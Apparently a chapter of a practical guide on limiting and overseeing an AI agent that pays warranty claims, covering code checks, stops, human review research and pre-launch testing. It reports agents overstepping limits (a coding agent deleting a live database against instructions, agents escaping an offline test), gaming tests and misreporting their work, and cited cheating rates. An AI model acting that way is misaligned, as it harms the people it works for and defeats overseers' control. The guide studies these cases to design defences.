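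Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody should control a transaction from beginning to end. The agent that pays claims shouldn't be able to change a customer's bank details, the warranty terms or its own limits, so that a single error or planted instruction can't complete a fraud. Each such change then requires an extra handover, which adds some delay. Using another agent for the second role costs less than using a person, but the two agents may well make the same mistakes.

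### Approvals and checks outside the model

Requiring approval before an irreversible step gives a person the chance to catch a mistake before it becomes permanent. For the retailer, that step is sending the payment. It can't approve 7,200 payments a month by hand, but it could approve those above €500. If 2% exceed that amount, 144 approvals at 12 minutes each would take about 29 hours. The retailer had planned to spend the 40 reviewer hours left after the doubtful claims on random checks, leaving aside the time it needs for refusals. The approvals would reduce those checks from 200 to 56 a month. People who get too many approval requests also start approving them without reading.

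A check in ordinary code is a small program between the agent and the payment system. It can reject a payment if the retailer has already paid the claim, if the amount exceeds the purchase price or if the purchase is more than 24 months old. A customer's arguments can't change the result. But the check works only for conditions that someone can write as a rule, so it can't distinguish a defect from damage. Someone also has to update it whenever the warranty terms change.

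Writing the same conditions into the agent's instructions is easier but weaker. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. One document lets the agent accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, while another sends every difference involving medical equipment to the compliance team. The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, propose a shared store of such rules, so that lowering the limit to €100 takes one change and reaches every agent. They say the store informs agents but doesn't formally constrain them. An agent given the new limit could therefore still accept a difference of €180.

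Instructions can reduce cheating by AI agents, but they aren't enough to enforce a limit. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that the strictest of several instructions not to cheat lowered the cheating rate of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. A payment limit that failed that often, about one time in twelve, would be inadequate. Dang, who works for a security company, told five models to cheat in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* and found that one fixed check on their tool use cut successful cheats by about 79%. About a fifth still succeeded, so one check is rarely enough.

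### Trial runs, undo and a stop that works

In a trial run, the agent works out what it would do without carrying it out. The retailer can run the agent this way for a few weeks before launch and can also require a trial run before any large batch. If the agent must first show "412 claims, €61,800", a manager who expected a dozen claims will probably notice the discrepancy. A trial run adds a few minutes to each batch, and during the weeks before launch the retailer must still pay employees to do the work that the agent is simulating. A trial run can't show how customers or other systems would have reacted.

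Being able to undo a step limits the harm from errors that get past the other controls. The retailer can hold each payment for 24 hours before the bank sends it, although customers then wait a day longer for their money. It can also keep a daily copy of its claims data where the agent can't reach it. Some steps can't be undone, such as emailing a customer that their claim has failed, so these need approval or a check beforehand.

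The stop should cut off the agent's access to its tools, because a message telling it to stop works only if the agent complies. The stop also has to cover payments already in a queue and any other agents that the first one has started. An agent that stops halfway may have paid a claim without recording it and could pay it again after a restart, so the retailer has to compare the bank's records with its own before switching the agent back on. People hesitate to stop the agent because of the work that builds up. After three days without it, the retailer has 720 unpaid claims, which take 144 hours to process by hand. The retailer should decide in advance who may stop the agent without asking anyone, and should test the stop regularly.

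### A set of limits for the warranty agent

The agent in this example may pay a claim or pass it to an employee, but it can't refuse one. This limit follows a cautious reading of European law. The "decision owner" is the named person accountable for how the warranty decision performs.

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read the claim, purchase record and warranty terms; add notes; request a payment | The system denies anything else and logs the attempt |
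| Single payment | €500 | An employee approves or rejects it |
| Daily total | €50,000 | Payments wait until the next day, or until the decision owner raises the cap |
| Share paid | 90% of the last 200 claims | The agent stops and an employee examines a sample |
| Separation of duties | No changes to bank details, warranty terms or these limits | Someone outside the claims team makes the change |
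| Checks in code | One payment per claim; no more than the purchase price; purchase within 24 months | The program rejects the payment |
| Batches | 20 claims from one instruction | The agent lists the claims and the total, and a manager confirms |
| Undo | A 24-hour hold on every payment | Any claims employee can cancel it |
| Stop | Any claims employee can cut off the agent's access; monthly test | Open claims go to employees |

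The limits overlap on purpose. A payment of ten times the right amount should fail the purchase price check. If a wrong price in the database lets it through, it will often exceed €500, and it will still count towards the daily cap. The numbers are guesses until the retailer has a few weeks of its own data.

### Incidents and the limits they lacked

The best-known failure happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent deleted the live database, with records on over 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible and announced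 that the company would separate development and live databases.

The agent was instructed not to make changes, but its access wasn't limited to prevent them. Lemkin was able to undo the changes it made, but he nearly didn't try because the agent had said they couldn't be undone.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service had been down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed human error, saying that access controls had been misconfigured, and said the incident affected a single service in one region. It added that it now required a second person's review for access to live systems. The two accounts differ mainly on the cause. By Amazon's account, the agent acted with an engineer's permissions,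 which were broader than intended, so the missing limits were access restricted to what the task required and approval before the change.

A documented limit can also fail in practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity test escaped a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A warranty agent has neither that task nor those skills, but its owner should also test whether its barriers work.

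Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, including 622 of destructive actions and 121 of irreversible or critical harm. Nearly four in five of all the reports describe little or no damage. A language model sorted the reports, nobody verified the events, and there is no count of the times an agent did its job, so the collection can help identify what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

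### Anthropic's shop trials

Anthropic has published first-hand accounts of an AI agent running a small shop. In the first trial, which lasted about a month in 2025, its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work. *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts and gave some goods away. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

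Two simple checks in code would have prevented much of this: a minimum price based on each item's cost, and payment details the agent couldn't change. Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing tools and instructions, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to agree.

The second phase used newer models and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic counts the set procedures among the most effective changes and concludes that "bureaucracy matters". However, the trial can't separate the effect of these procedures from that of the newer models,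 and customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent that had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. A retailer that tries to separate duties by having one agent approve another's payments should expect similar results.

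Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids, but a colleague who knew about the law stopped it. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ people. Both cases lacked a list of the commitments the agent could make and a requirement that a person approve anything else. Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who also found ways to get goods for free. Current models would probably run the shop better than those from 2025, but a missing price floor is a fault in the shop's design, whichever model runs it.

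### Whether to believe an agent that reports it has finished

An agent can also appear to complete a task by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

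| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

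Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters a lot. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A retailer shouldn't apply the rates directly to its own claims. At a rate of 0.8%, the best model would cheat on 72 of the 9,000 claims it handles each month. But Gray Swan designed its scenarios to measure cheating, and a routine claim for a broken kettle probably offers less opportunity to cheat.

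Agents' working conditions also affect whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents using six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. If several agents share a record of past claims, the retailer should therefore remove bad examples from it as well as correct them.

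Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this after cybersecurity tests in which every model had attempted to cheat at least sometimes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

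Records that an agent can't edit are better evidence of what it did than its own reports. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident, provided someone reviewed the records.

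For the warranty agent, this means comparing its reports with the bank's records every day. If the agent reports 240 payments and the bank shows 236, four customers may not have been paid. The comparison won't reveal a payment that the retailer didn't owe, or a claim that the agent marked as settled without answering the customer. If the retailer judges the agent by how many claims it closes, the retailer should regularly ask a few customers whose claims were closed what they received.

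## Making human review catch errors

The routing rule and the limits on the warranty agent both rely on an employee to notice when a decision is wrong. The earlier calculations assumed that employees catch 70% of the system's errors, but experiments on human review suggest that the retailer shouldn't assume this, or even that its reviewers improve the decisions at all.

### What organisations assume about reviewers

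The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic. The examples in the table are invented.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions it was built for | Customers start sending videos instead of photos |
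| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It is confident about a product it has never seen |
| The system's output doesn't influence the reviewer | An employee who reads "refuse" starts looking for signs of a fall |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The employee accepts every recommendation |
| The reviewer has the authority to decide | Paying a claim against the system's advice needs a manager's signature |
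| People and machines do better together | The employee changes clear cases and misses the doubtful ones |
| The reviewer has the means to override the system | Accepting takes one click, and changing the decision takes a form |
| Explanations improve the review | A fluent explanation makes a wrong refusal convincing |
| Review makes up for the system's faults | The retailer launches a system that it knows is bad at judging cracks |
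| The reviewer knows what to do | Nobody has said whether to check the photos or only the form |
| The reviewer is able to do it | The employee is on the fortieth claim of the day |
| The reviewer has the right intentions | The employee's bonus shrinks when the retailer pays more claims |

The EDPS gives two real examples of organisations making it harder for staff to review automated decisions properly. Advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on benefits, many employees processed the notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

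Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that a rule requiring human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, since people assume a reviewer will catch its mistakes. If the reviewer can't, the public gains no protection, and the agency faces less scrutiny than it would without the rule. If the retailer's reviewers caught only 20% of errors, 160 of the 200 wrong decisions among its riskiest 1,000 claims would reach customers with an employee's approval.

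Green's argument depends on how many errors reviewers actually catch, which varies a lot between studies.

### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

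| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show exactly how much harm the wrong advice did. The 12 images may also have been harder than the rest, although that seems unlikely to explain gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A real system should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which could make its errors harder to catch because readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

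A later study points to one possible mechanism. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at these cases.

Reviewers who intervene may still pick the wrong cases. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich. The participants predicted how well American teenagers had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each teenager and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged and 184 could adjust it.

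Participants who could adjust the model's estimates were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small errors. When they changed a bad estimate, they tended to change it too little, and overall their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The participants had no information that the model lacked, and nobody told them during the experiment how far off they were. An employee who sees only the photo the system has already judged, and never hears what the workshop found, is in much the same position.

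Reviewers may also fail to correct unfair advice. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, covering recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS doesn't report the size of these effects, but the result is a reason for organisations to be cautious about relying on human reviewers to prevent discrimination.

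### People approving an AI agent's work

AI agents change the reviewer's task to judging a series of actions or a finished piece of work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet.

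People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven unrequested actions. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven, and approved 46%. A third group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% when people approved each action.

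Some of these approvals were sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the first group's approval rate to 32%. Participants had nothing real to lose, and the comparison between groups is weaker than it looks because Yan assigned some of the third group after random assignment had ended. Still, 12 of the 34 people in the first group approved the deletion of a file they had never asked the assistant to delete. Requiring the agent to ask only postpones the decision, so if the retailer already knows that its agent should never take an action, it should block that action in code.

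Checking finished work can be just as difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake that these checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 mistakes (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result as 4 or 5 out of 5.

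Some reviewers ran only generic checks, while others found evidence of the mistake but misread it. A claims employee might likewise run only a generic check, confirming that a form is complete without checking whether the receipt is for the product in the photo.

A better display may save reviewers time without improving their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent's work, adding lists of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new screen, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Across the paper's three small studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable.

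The retailer therefore can't use its reviewers' confidence to judge whether they are catching errors. Their attention will also probably fade if they are asked for approval too often, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue".

### Evidence that people and AI can do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical variation between individual results. Combining people and AI helped when the people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

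The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers did only small checks of their own. Still, the pattern is fairly convincing because it appears in two nearly separate sets of studies.

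For the retailer, the averages are mainly a reason to be careful with sales claims. A supplier may truthfully say that employees make fewer errors with its system, even if the system would make fewer still without them. The averages don't show whether the retailer needs reviewers, because people sometimes perform better than the system and because the experiments include creative tasks that have little to do with checking a warranty claim.

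The most encouraging result comes from child protection in an American county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for only some families. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change. Notes from the teams' meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in the family, and the teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

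This trial tested the effect of giving people an algorithm, not the effect of adding human review to an algorithm's decisions. Testing the latter would have required a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done and concluded that the teams with the algorithm's score probably did better, but that comparison relies on modelling rather than random assignment.

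Showing admissions officers an algorithm's score seemed to have little effect on their decisions at a selective American university. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) built two similarly accurate models to score 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

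The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a higher score might still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers catch errors, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. Officers who ignored the scores completely would produce the same result, and they would disregard helpful scores as well as misleading ones.

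Judges often depart from algorithmic advice too. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on scores that predict outcomes such as reoffending. They found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and little evidence on when judges' overrides make decisions better or worse.

Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review found mixed results. Workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. After a Kentucky reform tied recommended bail conditions to risk scores, judges overrode the recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

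### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that reviewers help when they know something the system doesn't. The child protection teams had the details of the latest report, while the algorithm relied on past records. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the reviewers and the model had the same nine facts. This explanation is an inference from a few studies that also differ in many other ways. In a post about the experiment, Sele and Chugunova say the outcome probably depends on the context, including the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the system's inputs.

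Skill also helps reviewers catch errors, but even skilled reviewers miss many. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones, but still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

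People also do better when something signals a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily noticed mistakes when an automatic check failed. A failed check also seemed to help them with the next task. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those numbers are small, but a warning may not keep people alert for long.

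Finally, some experiments resemble real jobs more closely than others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the evidence for coming from controlled studies of artificial tasks. Participants may try less hard than they would at work, or harder because they know someone is watching. Real jobs also bring incentives, such as those that pushed the Robodebt employees to work quickly.

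This suggests that when a crack looks blurry in a photo, sending the product to the workshop will probably help the retailer more than having an employee look at the same photo the system used.

### A procedure for reviewers

The simplest change is to hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which members of the public judged fictional defendants with advice from a supposed AI. Wrong advice led to more errors when people saw it before judging. This is partly inevitable, because advice can't affect a judgement already made.

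Whether people then stand by their judgement matters more. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice performed better and followed it less often, but still followed it sometimes.

The reviewer should also see the evidence, such as the photos, the receipt and the customer's messages, and not just the system's explanation. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but they stress that such comparisons don't establish the cause. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. Their choices became less accurate when the software was wrong and gave a simple explanation.

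More time probably helps reviewers catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the mistake after finding it. Participants who fixed the mistake also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), so a manager who judges reviewers by their clicks may reward the wrong ones.

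A second review of the riskiest 1,000 claims would cost €6,000. If the first reviewer misses 60 errors, a second who also catches 70% would find 42 of them, saving €6,300. In practice the saving would be smaller, because two people tend to miss the same blurry cracks and the second reviewer also changes some correct decisions. The retailer should probably reserve second reviews for very large claims.

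The table lists the steps that make sense for the retailer and the support for each.

| Step | What the retailer does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Employees record "pay" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears, and give a reason if they then change their mind | Experiments, mostly with members of the public |
| Show the evidence | The photos, receipt and messages open before any score or explanation | Reasoning; experiments on explanations are mixed |
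| Train on failures | New reviewers practise on claims that the system got wrong | Experiments that the EDPS cites |
| Allow time | Employees get 12 minutes per doubtful claim and no bonus for speed | A correlation, plus reasoning |
| Protect disagreement | Employees can overrule the system without a manager's approval, and nobody counts overrides against them | Reasoning, and cases such as the Polish job centres |
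| Rotate | Employees switch to other work after two hours, and the person who checks the reviewers changes every year | Reasoning |
| Keep unaided skill | Employees decide 50 claims a month with no recommendation at all | Reasoning, and the link between skill and errors found |

The unaided claims also show how often employees are right without the system. The retailer needs to know this to judge whether employees and the system together do better than either alone. If employees make fewer errors on doubtful claims without the system's advice than with it, the retailer should stop showing them the advice.

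According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch also suggests measures such as displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system produces its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but the mammography experiment didn't test them. Accountability could backfire if employees conclude that following the system is the safest way to avoid blame.

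### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Real errors are hard to count because nobody knows about the ones that reviewers miss. Planting known errors solves this problem. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already work with a version of this method, called threat image projection. The EDPS explains that the software occasionally inserts a realistic but fictional threat into an image and then shows the screener whether they found it.

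The retailer can do something similar with old claims for which it knows the right answer, for example because the workshop inspected the product. Claims that the system got wrong are best, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Someone changes the names and dates and adds 20 of these claims a month to the 1,000 doubtful ones. The software must keep the results from reaching customers or the payment system. Reviewers should know that the retailer runs such tests, but not which claims are tests.

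At 12 minutes each, 20 planted claims take four hours a month. After three months, reviewers have seen 60. If they corrected 42, the catch rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 58% and 82%. Halving the margin would take four times as many planted errors, or 240.

This range is wide but narrow enough for the retailer's decisions. With 1% false overrides, reviewing the riskiest group pays off at any catch rate above about 24%. Reviewing the middle group, where the system is wrong 5% of the time, doesn't pay off even at a catch rate of 82%. The test is much less useful for judging individual reviewers. If four reviewers see 15 planted errors each, the margin of error for one who catches 70% is about 23 percentage points either way.

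The retailer should also look at the results by error type. Suppose that reviewers corrected 35 of 37 wrong purchase dates but only seven of 23 misjudged cracks. The overall catch rate is still 70%, but it depends on the mix of errors that the retailer planted. If the system's real errors are split evenly between the two types, the true catch rate is closer to 62%.

Reviewers need a separate test for false overrides, using old claims that the system decided correctly. This test needs more cases because the rate of false overrides is low. If reviewers leave all 60 correctly decided claims unchanged, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, they would wrongly overturn 40 of the 800 correct decisions in the riskiest group every month.

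Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert, especially if they learn immediately when they miss one. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through an experiment, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. If alertness fades as quickly as it seemed to in that experiment, spreading the planted errors over the month should work better than a single test day. Planting too many could make reviewers more watchful than they are in ordinary work, and the measured catch rate would then be too high.

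### Reading the override rate

A low override rate can be a sign that reviewers are approving decisions without checking them. This matters because many organisations will be tempted to count overrides, which the software already records, instead of planting errors. In the riskiest group of 1,000 claims, the system makes 200 wrong decisions and 800 right ones. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the right decisions make 140 + 8 = 148 overrides. If they catch only 20% of the errors, they make 40 + 8 = 48.

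But the same number of overrides can come from very different reviewers and systems:

| Situation | Wrong decisions before review | Catch rate | False overrides | Overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 200 | 70% | 1% | 148 | 68 |
| Inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20% | 1% | 48 | 168 |
| Erratic reviewers | 200 | 20% | 13.5% | 148 | 268 |
| Careful reviewers, better system | 50 | 70% | 1% | About 45 | About 25 |

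The erratic reviewers make the same number of overrides as the careful ones, but they leave more errors than there were before the review. The careful reviewers with a better system make slightly fewer overrides than the inattentive ones. An organisation that improves its system should expect the override rate to fall, and cannot conclude from this alone that its reviewers have become lazy.

The same caution applies to published figures. The EDPS mentions an external audit that found Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, although just 18% of those it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. People may well be agreeing with these systems too often, but a high-risk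 rating doesn't mean that reoffending is certain, and the agreement rates don't show how many of the wrong ratings people corrected.

To interpret its own rate, the retailer can recheck the 148 overrides and a random sample of the 852 decisions that reviewers left alone. Suppose 140 of the overrides were right and 14 of 200 sampled decisions (7%) were wrong. Reviewers then missed about 60 errors among the 852, so they caught 140 of roughly 200 errors, or 70%. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 61% to 83%. If reviewers caught a much larger share of the planted errors than this estimate, the planted errors were probably too easy.

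A sudden change in one reviewer's override rate is also worth investigating if the software assigns claims to reviewers at random. But the retailer shouldn't set a target for overrides. Employees who must change 15% of decisions can meet the target by changing correct ones, and every valid claim they refuse this way harms a customer the system would have paid.

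## Testing a system before it decides

The retailer can test its warranty system in four stages: on old claims, alongside employees without its decisions taking effect, on a small random share of real claims, and then on a share that increases in steps. The later stages cost more and expose more customers to mistakes, so it is best to find as many faults as possible in the early ones.

### Replaying past claims

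In a replay, the retailer runs the system on claims it settled long ago and compares the results with the right answers. This takes only hours and can't harm a customer. The retailer must set the test claims aside before anyone adjusts the system, because a system tuned on 500 claims will score better on those 500 than on new ones.

The hard part of testing is establishing the right decision for each claim. It's better to have an experienced employee recheck each test claim, without seeing the original decision or the system's, than to rely on what employees decided at the time. A second experienced employee can settle any disagreement. If the original decisions were wrong on 4% of claims, a perfect system would score 96% against them, and one that copied the mistakes would score 100%. A system that learned to refuse claims for expensive products because employees often did would also score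 well, whether or not those refusals were right.

Rechecking past decisions can't recover facts that nobody recorded, such as the real cause of a crack when the retailer refused the claim after seeing only a photo. Lenders have the same problem because they can't observe whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. A replay is therefore weak at finding wrong refusals. The retailer can collect some of the missing facts by paying 100 randomly chosen customers to send in their products before it decides their claims.

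A replay can also mislead if the test environment differs from the real one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the company's new models to forecast how often each would misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that the replay imitated badly. The retailer should restore each claim's record to its state on the day of the decision, so that the system can't find the outcome in it.

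Old conversations also lack the customer's reply when the system asks for something the employee didn't, such as a photo. The digital bank Nubank deals with this by having a language model play the customers. As Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Screen Before You Serve*, the bank sets a pass mark, runs each new version of its card-support agent through simulated conversations, and tries a version on real customers only if it passes. The simulated customers wrote too much. Customers wrote at most 50 words in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst of four versions. It couldn't test the bank's own computer systems, because it made up their replies too.

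### Running in parallel without effect

In a parallel run, often called shadow mode, the system receives claims as they arrive and records what it would do, while employees decide as before. The retailer rechecks every claim on which the system and the employees disagree, plus a random sample of the others, since both can make the same mistake. The employees must not see the system's answers, or they may start to follow them.

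A parallel run can reveal faults that only appear with live data and real timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that control robots. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults caught before activation, and the parallel run found the other 40%. The split will differ for office software, but a replay can easily omit events such as late photos and duplicate emails.

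A parallel run can't show what effect the system's decisions would have had. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, while officials distributed rental assistance as usual. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and the existing process had missed 17 people whom the model would have put forward for help. This is good evidence that the model found people in need, but it doesn't show that the money would have kept them housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial next.

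### A randomised pilot and a release in steps

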